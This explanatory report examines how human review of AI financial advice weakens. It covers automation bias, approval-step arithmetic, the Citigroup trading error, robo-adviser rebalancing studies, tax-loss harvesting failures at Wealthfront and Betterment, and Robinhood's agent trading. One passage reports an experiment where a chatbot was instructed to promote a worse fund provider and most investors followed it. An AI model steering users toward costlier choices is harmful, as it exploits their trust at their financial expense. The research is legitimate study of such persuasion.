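A draft usually leaves some decisions to the reader. In one example from Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 advised a 26-year-old earning $68,810 to keep three to six months of essential expenses in a savings account and to invest perhaps 15–25% of gross pay, or about $10,300 to $17,200 a year. The saver would still have to choose an amount, a fund and an account, and might need to account for an upcoming rent increase.

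The researchers needed exact amounts for their simulation, so they gave the advice to a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, with fixed rules for turning text into numbers. It produced $5,400 for safe savings and $12,445 for diversified share funds. The $12,445 figure was precise enough to act on, even though nobody had decided it was right for this person.

A system at the Recommend level gives a real client advice precise enough to send to a broker. It might propose putting $60,000 in a named share fund and $40,000 in a named bond fund, rather than telling the client to "consider a broad share fund and keep some money safe." The orders can then be placed without any further thought about the house deposit. The adviser and client can still change the amounts, but they no longer have to work them out, and the easiest thing to do is to place the orders as written.

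## Why human review weakens when the model's output is the default

Once the system can send orders itself, the adviser only has to click "approve". The firm can still truthfully tell clients that a person reviews every trade, but it may know little about how many mistakes those reviews catch.

A pre-filled proposal undermines four things a reviewer needs to be an effective check: facts that could show the proposal is wrong, their own view of what would be right, time to compare that view with the proposal, and an easy way to refuse it.

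The client's need for a house deposit is recorded in meeting notes, but the approval screen doesn't direct the adviser to them. An adviser building the portfolio from scratch would have to decide how much cash to keep and might remember the deposit then, whereas an adviser reviewing a finished 60/40 portfolio checks whether it looks reasonable, and it does. If the firm has raised caseloads because software now does the drafting, the adviser may have only three minutes for each client. Rejecting the portfolio also takes more work than accepting it, because the adviser must work out other amounts, record a reason and perhaps explain a delay.

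*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by Parasuraman and colleagues. The scale separates two arrangements that firms may both describe as human review. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At step six, it carries out the suggestion unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. If the adviser is ill for a day, the step-five system does nothing, while the step-six system trades. Step six therefore counts here as acting autonomously, because the system can trade without anyone's approval.

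### Following bad output and missing what it leaves out

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems it fails to flag. It is much older than language models. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers documented it in aviation decades ago. Its causes are technical, psychological and social.

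The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows output that is wrong, as when the adviser approves the 60/40 portfolio despite the deposit recorded in the notes. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the software warns when a client has more than 10% of their money in one company, but counts only shares the client owns directly. If a client's two funds both invest heavily in the same company, the software gives no warning, and the adviser, used to relying on the warnings, doesn't check.

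Reading the proposal more carefully can prevent the first mistake. It helps much less with the second, because the reviewer has to look for a problem without any sign that there is one.

### The arithmetic of a better model

How many mistakes reach clients depends on the reviewer as well as the model:

errors that get through = proposals × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that a human reviewer finds and stops. The figures below are illustrative.

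| | Proposals | Wrong | Catch rate | Errors made | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, careful reviewers | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 20 | 4 |
| Better model, equally careful reviewers | 1,000 | 0.5% | 80% | 5 | 1 |
| Better model, relaxed reviewers | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 5 | 4.5 |
| Better model, careful reviewers, more work | 4,000 | 0.5% | 80% | 20 | 4 |

The better model makes a quarter as many errors, but if reviewers relax enough, slightly more errors reach clients than with the old model. Clients are better off with the new model as long as reviewers catch more than 20% of its errors, so reviewers have to become very lax to cancel the whole improvement. The last row shows that a firm can also lose the gain by putting four times as many proposals through the same process.

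Reviewers have an understandable reason to relax when a model improves, because they find fewer errors. Someone who reviews 20 proposals a day and catches 80% of the older model's errors will stop one about every three working days. With the better model and the same catch rate, the reviewer will stop one every two and a half weeks. If the catch rate then drops to 10%, the reviewer will stop one error every 100 working days and miss one about every 11. To the reviewer, the system looks almost perfect, which is a reason to check even less.

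Reviewers may become less careful when they trust a model. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much screened CVs worse and, in his phrase, fell "asleep at the wheel". Reviewers who remain just as careful could also catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. A better model will probably stop inventing savings accounts before it stops overlooking house deposits, so the remaining errors may be the hardest to see.

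### What people do with bad advice

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested whether investors notice bad advice in an experiment with 3,700 participants in April and May 2026. Participants first chose how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%.

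Which provider was better depended on the amount invested, whatever the market did. For someone investing 45 units a period, A leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91, or 39.1 units before market returns, and B leaves (45 − 6) × 0.97, or 37.8. For someone investing 100 units, B leaves more than A, 91.2 units compared with 89.2. Checking the advice took one subtraction and one multiplication for each provider.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. Others could talk to a chatbot or to another participant. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to promote one provider or the other. The other participant earned a commission if the investor chose a particular provider.

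| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, described neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without professional training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

About two thirds of investors ended up with the worse provider when the neutral chatbot promoted it, even though they had all the figures, had real money at stake, and could ignore the advice without penalty. Telling them that the bank stood to gain made no measurable difference. Most of them seem to have lacked an answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. The percentages may not carry over to one-click approval, because an approval screen doesn't present arguments as this chatbot did, but the experiment shows that having the facts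 on the screen gives little protection.

The chatbot in that experiment was instructed to give bad advice, but the one studied in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) did so by accident. The researchers gave each participant an investor to play, such as one who wanted steady dividends from established companies. A chatbot interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies' shares, one at a time. Afterwards, the participant ranked the four shares, and the researchers compared the ranking with a financial expert's, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

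The chatbot's users scored 0.11 with no information about the investor. They scored 0.48 when the chatbot had correctly picked up more than half of the investor's preferences in the interview. When it had not, they did worse than with no information, scoring −0.23, which means they tended to prefer the shares that suited their investor least.

The participants also had trouble telling good advisers from bad ones. They rated the personalised chatbot and the uninformed one about the same on six of seven questions, including how far they trusted it. They were more willing to use the extroverted chatbot than the conscientious one, although the extroverted chatbot's users produced rankings that matched the expert's less closely (0.12 against 0.26). The final analysis included only 60 people, all from one university, and the study used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now old. Current models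 would probably misread fewer clients, but clients might still not notice the remaining misreadings, because fluent replies do little to reveal them.

People who make a choice before seeing an AI's recommendation keep part of that choice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. The employees then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one cautious, and could revise their choice. Some 81% revised, and 95% of those moved towards the AI's portfolio, covering about half the distance. The gap between the two groups' final choices was 37% of the gap between the two AI portfolios.

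If two models differed by 40 percentage points in how much they would put into shares, a pass-through of 37% would change the amount held in shares in a $100,000 account by about $15,000, depending only on which model the firm used. The advice changed how much risk people took, but the choice between the two AI portfolios made no detectable difference to return per unit of risk. The experiment used GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in spring 2024. Everyone chose a portfolio before seeing the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how far people would have followed one that was already filled in.

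Professionals have more knowledge to check a model's output against. Yang and colleagues asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to judge whether personal loans would be good investments for customers. Each banker assessed ten loans, saw an AI model's rating of the default risk, and then gave a final recommendation. These recommendations matched the AI's in only 70% of cases, so the bankers were not simply approving its output, but their changes did not measurably improve accuracy. They were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

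The researchers then gave investment advice to 137 of the bank's customers, who had €100 to invest in each of ten loans. Customers followed the advice more closely when they believed a banker had worked on it, especially for riskier loans. A further online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable rather than leading them to expect better advice. Following the advice was worthwhile here because it was right for seven of the ten loans. But clients would feel the same comfort about a bad proposal that an adviser had approved in a few seconds, and they may check it less because someone else appears to have checked it.

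### Why approval rates say little

Surveys show that many people act on AI's financial advice. OBA's *Bankers, customers increasingly eye AI for financial future* (2026) reports a survey by the American bank Wells Fargo in which 19% of adults had used AI for financial advice. Two-thirds, presumably of those users, said they had acted on AI's suggestions, and 90% of that group called the ideas profitable or worthwhile. These self-reports about taking advice don't show how often customers approve an agent's requests or how many eventually turn approvals off.

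Even exact approval rates would be hard to interpret. Suppose 2% of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers never refuse a sound one. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors approves 98.4% of proposals, and one who catches 10% approves 99.8%. With the better model, which gets 0.5% of proposals wrong, the rates are 99.6% and 99.95%. A customer who approves nearly everything may be careless or may be using a good system. A broker such as Robinhood, which has an approval setting for agents, would learn more from how long customers spend on each request, whether they open the details, and whether they stop requests that the broker knows are wrong.

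### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A well-documented failure of an approval screen involved human error and no AI. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order became a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

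The trader did check the amount. One field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, but its price feed was down, so the software used −1 in place of the missing price and the field read −58,000,000. This looked like the amount the trader intended. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56, a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft warnings, which a trader can override. The pop-up had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all".

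Reading the whole list at two seconds a line would have taken almost 24 minutes. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom. The missing price had also affected that warning, which showed only a message that the total could not be found. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down. A final box then showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

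| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader confirmed the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended others during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
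| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | | $1.4 billion |

The trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, which is the main reason only $1.4 billion of shares were sold. An index of European shares outside Britain still fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. At 09:07, the trader opened a risk report, saw a large and growing bet against European shares, and went back to find the mistake. The trader cancelled the orders at 09:10, after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

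The staff responsible for catching such errors missed this one. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading the news to learn why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later. The trader had made something like an error of commission by trusting a wrong number on a screen, while the second team's failure was closer to an error of omission, because its filter had removed most of the alerts it needed to see.

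Having a clear view of the right answer made matters worse, because the trader expected 58 million, saw 58 million and looked no further. The long list of warnings did not help, because it mixed trivial and serious ones, and the trader could dismiss all the soft ones with a single click. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that the design may have trained traders over time to click without reading. The choice of buttons also made refusing laborious, since "Cancel all" meant building the basket again.

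An approval screen for an AI agent can calculate a total from a stale price, bury the one serious warning among routine ones, and force a client to accept all 30 trades to get the 29 sensible ones.

### Experts and harmful overrides

Human review weakens more in some settings than in others. Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed 37 studies of people working with AI on data and found conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias at all. The results conflict even among studies of similar systems, in which the computer suggests one option and the person decides. Experts can often judge a case from the raw data, which gives them an independent view that a beginner lacks. When the work becomes too demanding, some users accept whatever the system suggests and others stop using it, and researchers don't yet know why people respond differently.

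Most experiments are a poor guide to professional work because they test novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice, and 20 of them tested novices. The investors studied by Greubel and colleagues and the students studied by Takayanagi and colleagues are also closer to ordinary savers than to a trader who has handled the same kind of order for ten years. Even among savers, automation does not always lead to passivity. Choi and colleagues cite a study of French savings plans which found that robo-advice increased the attention investors paid.

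Experts also make the opposite mistake. Research cited by Yang and colleagues found that doctors, judges and supply-chain workers often discount AI advice, which may lead to worse results than the AI would have produced alone. In investing, Choukhmane and colleagues mention a study of an AI-powered adviser in which more intervention by users was associated with worse risk-adjusted returns. The interventions need not have caused the worse returns, since nervous investors may both intervene more and time their trades worse.

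The formula for errors that get through doesn't count sound proposals that a reviewer wrongly rejects. With the better model, 995 of 1,000 proposals are sound. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors stops four bad proposals. If the same reviewer also rejects 2% of the sound ones, the review adds about 20 mistakes, five times as many as it prevents.

Whether such a reviewer does more harm than good depends on how much each mistake costs. If wrongly refusing a rebalance delays it by a day and costs the client $10, twenty such refusals cost $200. A single house deposit invested by mistake could cost thousands, so a fairly fussy reviewer is worth having for suitability checks. On a trading desk, where an override may replace a good trade with a bad one of the same size, the reviewer can easily do more harm than good.

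### Remedies for weak review

None of the common remedies works reliably. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention helped people rely on AI appropriately, five reported a negative effect and six reported no explicit effect. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, adding a short rationale to the advice made no detectable difference to how closely people followed it. Earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues found that explanations could lead people to move too far towards the AI's prediction.

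Warning reviewers about automation bias is another weak remedy, although it is now in law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is enough, because the causes include the system's design and the organisation in which people use it. The duty also falls on the system's supplier rather than on the firm where the bias occurs.

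**Deciding before seeing the output** lets an adviser form the independent view that a pre-filled proposal takes away. The adviser might write down how much cash the client needs and a rough share for equities before opening the system's portfolio. The software could then highlight any large difference. For the client with the house deposit, the conflict between a note of "$30,000 in cash by spring" and a portfolio with no cash would be hard to miss.

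Yang and colleagues' bankers made their own decisions before seeing the AI's output. The researchers also showed them only the AI's risk rating and withheld its recommendation on whether to invest, so that the bankers would have to think about it. But neither they nor Choi and colleagues tested the opposite order, so their experiments don't show how much deciding first helps. The Korean savers who revised their choices still moved about halfway to the AI's portfolio, and the Citigroup trader had decided on $58 million before touching the screen. Deciding first also takes time, which removes much of the saving the firm bought the software for. It makes most sense for a few important facts, such as cash needs and the date of a large expense.

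A hard block stops an order that exceeds its limit whether or not anyone is paying attention. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked oversized baskets since 2013, and by May 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the incident and cut the limit on each share in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. Linklaters reads the two notices as showing that regulators now expect hard limits on the value of the whole basket, on the value of each share order, on that order's size relative to normal trading in the share, and on price.

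A block catches only what its author thought to measure, and only if the threshold is tight enough. A $3.9 billion basket would have passed the New York limit, even though it was 67 times the intended size. Thresholds can also become outdated. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, Citigroup raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the setting again until after the incident. For the client with $100,000, a block on orders larger than the account would not protect the deposit, but a rule that $30,000 must stay in cash until spring would protect it completely, provided that someone has entered the rule.

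A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting **test errors**. Suppose it mixes 20 deliberately wrong proposals into 1,000 real ones and, if a reviewer approves any of the 20, withdraws them before they reach the market. A reviewer with an 80% catch rate will stop about 16, and one with a 10% catch rate about 2. The firm could not measure this difference from the real errors, because there are only about five and it knows only about the ones somebody found. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, since about one proposal in 40 is now wrong instead of one in 200.

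The case for planting errors to test reviewers rests on arithmetic rather than results from a trading desk, and a planted error could be carried out if the firm fails to withdraw it. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. An order for $6 million in a $100,000 account tests only whether the reviewer is paying attention at all. To test whether reviewers read the client's notes, the firm needs to plant a recommendation that overlooks a deposit recorded there.

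**Reviewing fewer cases properly** can catch more errors in the same time, mainly if the firm can pick out the proposals likely to contain them. With 50 hours for 1,000 proposals, a firm can spend three minutes on each or 15 minutes on 200 of them. Suppose three-minute reviews catch 10% of errors and 15-minute reviews catch 80%. If the firm reviews every proposal, 4.5 of the better model's five errors will get through on average. If it picks 200 at random, they will contain about one error, so 4.2 will still get through, which is only slightly better. If it can pick 200 that contain three of the five errors, 2.6 will get through.

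The benefit therefore comes mostly from choosing the right cases. It is reasonable to review large trades, trades that are hard to reverse, and clients whose circumstances have recently changed. If an AI system chooses the cases, it may rank a client as low-risk because it missed the deposit, the same mistake that led it to propose the wrong portfolio. The firm should therefore choose some of the 200 at random, which also lets it estimate how many errors remain among the rest. If reviewers can still catch 80% of errors in three minutes, the firm should leave the process alone, because only one error gets through.

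The other 800 proposals would reach the market without a person judging them. They might still pass through an approval screen, but it would be more honest to treat them as autonomous trades and protect those clients with a clear mandate and firm limits.

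## Automatic rebalancing and the removal of the approval step

Rebalancing is a useful test of what happens when people stop approving trades, because someone has already made the hardest decision, how much to hold in shares. The remaining job is to keep the account near that target, which a short program can do.

### How the program decides to trade

The program values each holding at current prices and divides by the value of the whole account to get the holding's share. It then subtracts the target share. If the gap in either direction is larger than a set threshold, it trades:

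amount to sell = value of the holding − (destination share × value of the account)

If the result is negative, the program buys. It usually trades all the way back to the target allocation. For the client with $60,000 in a share fund and $40,000 in a bond fund, a program with a 5-point threshold would respond as follows if bond prices stayed flat.

| Share prices | Share fund | Whole account | Held in shares | What the program does |
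|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise 20% | $72,000 | $112,000 | 64.3% | Nothing |
| Rise 25% | $75,000 | $115,000 | 65.2% | Sells $6,000 of the share fund and buys bonds |
| Fall 25% | $45,000 | $85,000 | 52.9% | Sells $6,000 of the bond fund and buys shares |

A lower threshold keeps the portfolio closer to its target but can make the program trade too often. Whoever writes the rule also has to decide how often the program checks the portfolio and how far back towards the target it trades. *Rational rebalancing*, a paper from the fund company Vanguard, compares popular methods by these three choices.

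*The rebalancing edge*, a later Vanguard paper (Zhang, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2024), simulated ten years of a 60/40 portfolio 10,000 times. Its preferred rule checks the portfolio every day, trades when shares are 2 percentage points off target, and brings the gap back only to 1.75 points. Under this rule, the example client's program would act once shares had risen about 8.8%, and would sell $263 of the share fund, compared with $2,105 if it returned all the way to 60%. When markets fell sharply in March 2020, a portfolio rebalanced monthly could have drifted 7 points from its target and one rebalanced quarterly 10 points, while the threshold rule would have kept the gap to about 2.

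The claim that this rule also earns more is weaker. Zhang and colleagues estimate a yearly return of 7.19%, against 7.01% for monthly rebalancing, and attribute most of the difference to trading costs of 0.05% instead of 0.22%. But they get the 0.22% by multiplying the cost of one trade by the 120 trades in ten years. If that makes it a ten-year total, the saving is less than 0.02% a year, about a tenth of the difference in returns. Vanguard also uses this rule in its own funds, whose trades are far larger than a household's.

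Tax can cost a household much more than trading. In the example, the share fund cost $60,000 and is now worth $75,000, so a fifth of any sale is profit. Selling $6,000 produces a taxable gain of $1,200, and the client owes $180 at a 15% rate. If trading costs 0.05% each way, the sale and purchase together cost $6. In return, the client would lose $1,200 less if shares then fell by 20%.

A program can avoid the tax by rebalancing with new money. If the client deposited $10,000, putting all of it into bonds would restore the 60/40 mix without any sale. The program can also trade first in retirement accounts, where sales are usually tax-free.

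### When a robo-adviser asked first

The same program can send its orders at once, or message the client first and wait for approval.

In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied a robo-adviser that needed the client's approval for each rebalance. A large French asset manager introduced it in August 2017 for employee savings plans, in which workers divide part of their pay among funds that their employer offers. The robo-adviser used a questionnaire to propose a portfolio. If the portfolio later drifted too far from its target, the employee received an email and could log in to see a proposed rebalance, which the robo-adviser carried out only if the employee accepted. Subscribers received about one alert a year.

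By November 2018, the service was open to 646,884 employees, and 14,635 of them, about 2%, had subscribed. Bianchi and Brière followed the subscribers' accounts from January 2016 to June 2021 and compared them mainly with those of a random sample of about 19,000 "robo-curious" employees, who had started signing up but declined the service. Because they knew the formula for sending alerts, they could identify the months in which each of these employees would have received one.

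In those months, the robo-curious became about 10 percentage points more likely to rebalance, probably because they were reacting to the same market movements. The increase was about 29 points larger among subscribers who received a real alert. From the month before the alert to the month after, the robo-curious moved about 4 points further from their target for shares, while subscribers moved about half a point closer. The alerts therefore worked mainly by preventing drift. However, the "target" for the robo-curious was the portfolio they held when they answered the questionnaire, and some may never have meant to keep to it.

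Subscribers also logged in more often, even outside the month when they joined, at least until November 2018, when the researchers' login records end.

### What the approval step cost

Bianchi and Brière then calculated what subscribers would have earned if the robo-adviser had rebalanced immediately after every alert. The average gain from removing the approval step was tiny. They report about 0.025% a year in their introduction and 0.054% in their detailed analysis, or $25 and $54 a year on a $100,000 account. Between September 2017 and June 2021, subscribers earned a total of 12.61% and would have earned 12.85% with automatic rebalancing.

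The average effect is small, but it varied much more between investors. Automatic rebalancing would have earned at least 2.9 percentage points more a year for the 5% of investors who would have benefited most, and at least 1.3 points less for the 5% at the other end. Some investors gained by ignoring the alerts or acting late, although the study can't establish whether they had good reasons or were lucky.

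Investors responded to alerts less often when markets were falling. They normally rebalanced after 48% of alerts, but after only 22.5% in October to December 2018 and February to March 2020. When they rebalanced, they followed the robo-adviser's proposal about 85% of the time, and that share hardly changed in falling markets. Most investors who rejected the advice took no action.

In *Do robots make us better investors?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2025), Bianchi says that disciplined rebalancing matters most in such markets. Rebalancing keeps the account at its target, but whether it makes money depends on what prices do next. Suppose the example client's shares fall 25% and the program buys $6,000 more. If share prices then return to where they started, the account is worth $102,000, compared with $100,000 without the purchase. If they fall another 25%, it is worth $72,250 instead of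 $73,750. Both falls in the study were followed by fairly quick recoveries, so investors who didn't buy probably missed gains, though in a long decline they would have lost less by not buying.

These results estimate the financial cost of refusing sound proposals, but they provide little evidence of how well the approval step catches bad ones. The robo-adviser only proposed restoring a portfolio that the employee had already accepted, so its proposals probably contained few errors. Returns also don't reflect the best reasons for refusing. An employee who had just lost a job in March 2020 might sensibly have declined to buy shares, but any missed gain would still count as a cost in the study.

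The 98% of employees who did not subscribe might also have responded differently to the alerts, since people who choose a service that sends alerts are probably more willing to act on them. Bianchi and Brière tried to address this by comparing subscribers with several different groups. Subscribers' yearly returns were 2.6 percentage points higher than those of the robo-curious, 2.9 points higher than those of employees who ignored the offer, and 4.2 points higher than those of employees who never received it. Another method, based on how many colleagues had subscribed, gave a difference of 6.2 points. This wide range suggests that the higher returns partly reflect who subscribed.

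The evidence on alerts is stronger because it follows the same people before and after a message, but it comes from a plan in which switching funds was free. If rebalancing had incurred $180 in tax, more refusals would have been reasonable. Brière also works for Amundi, the asset manager whose records the study used, although the authors declare no material interest in the research. For a routine task with an agreed target, the study supports keeping the approval step if the client wants it, since it has very little downside for most people, but doesn't show that people would be worse off without it.

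### One fault in thousands of accounts

When one program trades for every client, a single mistake can affect all of them at once. Suppose 250 human advisers each serve 100 clients, and each adviser independently has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a tax rule. On average, 250 clients will be affected. If one program serves all 25,000 clients and has the same 1% chance of containing the mistake, the average is still 250, but there is a 99% chance that no clients are affected and a 1% chance that all 25,000 are.

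An approval step can help catch a fault that affects many clients, even if most of them barely read the screen. If a fault sends a wrong trade to 10,000 clients and only one in 1,000 notices and complains, the firm receives about ten complaints and can fix the fault for everyone. Without approvals, clients may still complain, but only after the trades have gone through. But this protection works only for faults that clients can see, and two American cases involved faults that were almost invisible.

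Both cases concerned tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment that has lost value so that the loss reduces the client's tax bill, then buying something similar to keep the portfolio much the same. If the example client's share fund fell from $60,000 to $50,000, the program could sell it and put the $50,000 into another broad share fund. The client could set the $10,000 loss against gains on other investments and save $1,500 at a 15% tax rate. Much of this tax is only delayed, because if the new fund rises to $60,000 and the client sells it, the $10,000 gain is taxable.

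The wash-sale rule limits tax-loss harvesting. According to the SEC, American investors can't deduct a loss if they buy the same or a "substantially identical" security within 30 days before or after the sale. Otherwise, they could sell a fund in the morning, buy it back in the afternoon and claim a loss while keeping the same investment.

The robo-adviser Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales, but according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), it did no such monitoring from October 2012 to mid-May 2016. Rebalancing could itself cause a wash sale. For example, one part of the program might sell a fund at a loss on 1 March, and another might buy some of it back on 15 March to correct the portfolio's mix. Even if both trades were executed as intended, the repurchase would cancel some of the tax benefit.

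At least 31% of the accounts in the harvesting service had wash sales. From 2014 to 2016, wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested, so the typical harm was probably small. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty in a settlement that also covered unrelated advertising failures. A client asked to approve the 15 March purchase would have seen an ordinary rebalance. The client would have had to remember the earlier sale and know the tax rule to object.

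Betterment, another robo-adviser, mostly failed by not trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes several problems with its harvesting service.

| Problem | Period | Accounts harmed | Tax benefits lost | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned accounts every other trading day while advertising daily scans | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | About $76 |
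| Did not disclose limits on harvesting for clients who combined Betterment's portfolios with another manager's | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million | At most about $310 |
| Two coding errors switched harvesting off | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | At most about $1,570 |

Only the last row involved coding errors. Betterment had chosen to scan less often because of limits on its trading volume, and had restricted combined portfolios to avoid tax problems such as wash sales. Both choices may have been defensible, but clients didn't know about them. The coding errors affected far fewer people but cost each of them much more.

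One error stopped two databases from exchanging information properly, and the other affected accounts held in joint trusts. Both caused the program to treat harvesting as off for clients who had switched it on. The errors lasted about two and a half years or more, and Betterment learned of one through an inquiry from another investment adviser and of the other through an inquiry from a client. It fixed the joint-trust error but told no other affected clients, because it wrongly concluded that the error had done no harm.

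An approval step would not have revealed either coding error, because the program had no trade to propose. A kill switch, which stops a system from sending orders, would not have helped either. The firm needed to regularly compare what the program should have done with what it did. For example, it could have listed every client who had chosen harvesting, then looked for accounts with large losses and no sales. Betterment might have struggled to produce that list, because the SEC found that the firm did not keep accurate records of who had switched the service on between March 2016 and October 2017.

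Betterment settled for $9 million, more than twice the roughly $4 million in tax benefits that clients had lost. Neither company admitted or denied the findings. In a statement reported by PLANADVISER, Betterment said the problems involved less than 1% of the losses it had harvested since 2014, and it expected the median payment to clients to be below $100. These figures are consistent with the small average loss from less frequent scanning, but they reveal little about the few hundred clients whose harvesting was off for years.

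### Telling an agent to "rebalance my portfolio"

The faults at Wealthfront and Betterment were at least repeatable, so engineers could find the rule responsible and identify the accounts it had affected. A language-model agent may choose part of the rule anew for each customer request, so its faults may not be repeatable.

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives customers sample instructions for agents that they connect to the broker. One is to rebalance a portfolio to 20% in one company and 80% in another. Unlike "rebalance my portfolio", this instruction includes the target, but the agent must still decide everything else. Its choices could lead to quite different trades for the example client, whose shares have risen.

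| Choice | One reasonable answer | Another reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with 64.3% in shares | 5 points: trade nothing | None: sell $4,800 |
| Destination, with 65.2% in shares | Back to 60%: sell $6,000 | Back to 61.75%: sell about $3,990 |
| Timing | Trade today | Wait for next month's deposit |
| Order type | Market order: trades at once at the available price | Limit order: sets a worst acceptable price but may not trade |
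| Shares to sell first | The oldest, perhaps with a large taxable gain | The newest, perhaps with almost no gain |

Each of these answers is reasonable, but they can conflict. If the agent sells the share fund with a market order and places a limit order for the bond fund, the sale may go through while the purchase waits. The client then holds $6,000 in cash, although cash was not part of the target or the instruction.

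Even the word "rebalance" is ambiguous. Robinhood (2026), in announcing the service, suggested that an investor interested in AI or semiconductors could have an agent "rebalance toward the strongest opportunities" at regular intervals. Rebalancing to a fixed target means selling some of whatever has risen most, but moving towards the strongest opportunities could mean buying more of it. An agent that misread the instruction would trade in the wrong direction.

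An agent that runs on a schedule also has more chances to change its decisions. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing a pre-release version, allows automated tasks to run as often as every minute. Frequent checks do little harm when the threshold is fixed, because most end without a trade. But an agent that re-evaluates the threshold each time could turn small price movements into a series of taxable sales.

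Tax is the hardest part to leave undecided. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools that let an agent look up what the customer paid for each holding, simulate an order and read any warnings before placing it. It lists no separate tool for checking wash sales. The Information reports that Robinhood has since given agents access to tax lots, which record the date and price of each batch of shares a customer bought. These records should help an agent choose which shares to sell.

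The agent can read all of a customer's Robinhood accounts, but a purchase at another broker can also cancel a tax loss. A spouse's purchase can also cancel the loss (O'Reilly, *30.6 Wash Sales*), as can an automatic reinvestment of dividends (Adams, 2024, *Watch Out for Wash Sales*). The agent must also judge whether two funds are "substantially identical", a term that neither Congress nor the tax authority has defined, according to Kiplinger's *The Wash Sale Rule*.

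The rules for Robinhood's own managed accounts leave less to interpretation. *Tax loss harvesting* lists conditions that include an account open for more than 30 days, a value of at least $3,000, and no recent trades that would make the loss a wash sale. A program can test each condition the same way every time, though it could miss a wash sale caused by a purchase made elsewhere.

Unlike a fixed rule, though, an agent can ask the client before trading whether they have shares at another broker or need cash soon. It could then write the answers into a rule: check once a month, trade only when the gap exceeds 5 points, use new deposits first, and stop for approval if the tax would exceed $100. The client could approve this rule once and leave an ordinary program to carry it out. In the example, the program would ask for approval before making the $6,000 sale, because the tax would be $180.

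## How AI agents place orders in customers' accounts

An agent can trade only if a broker accepts orders from it. Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May 2026, at first for shares only (Robinhood, 2026). Customers could connect an agent running on Claude, ChatGPT or another outside service. In late September, Robinhood introduced agents that customers can set up in its app instead of connecting their own.

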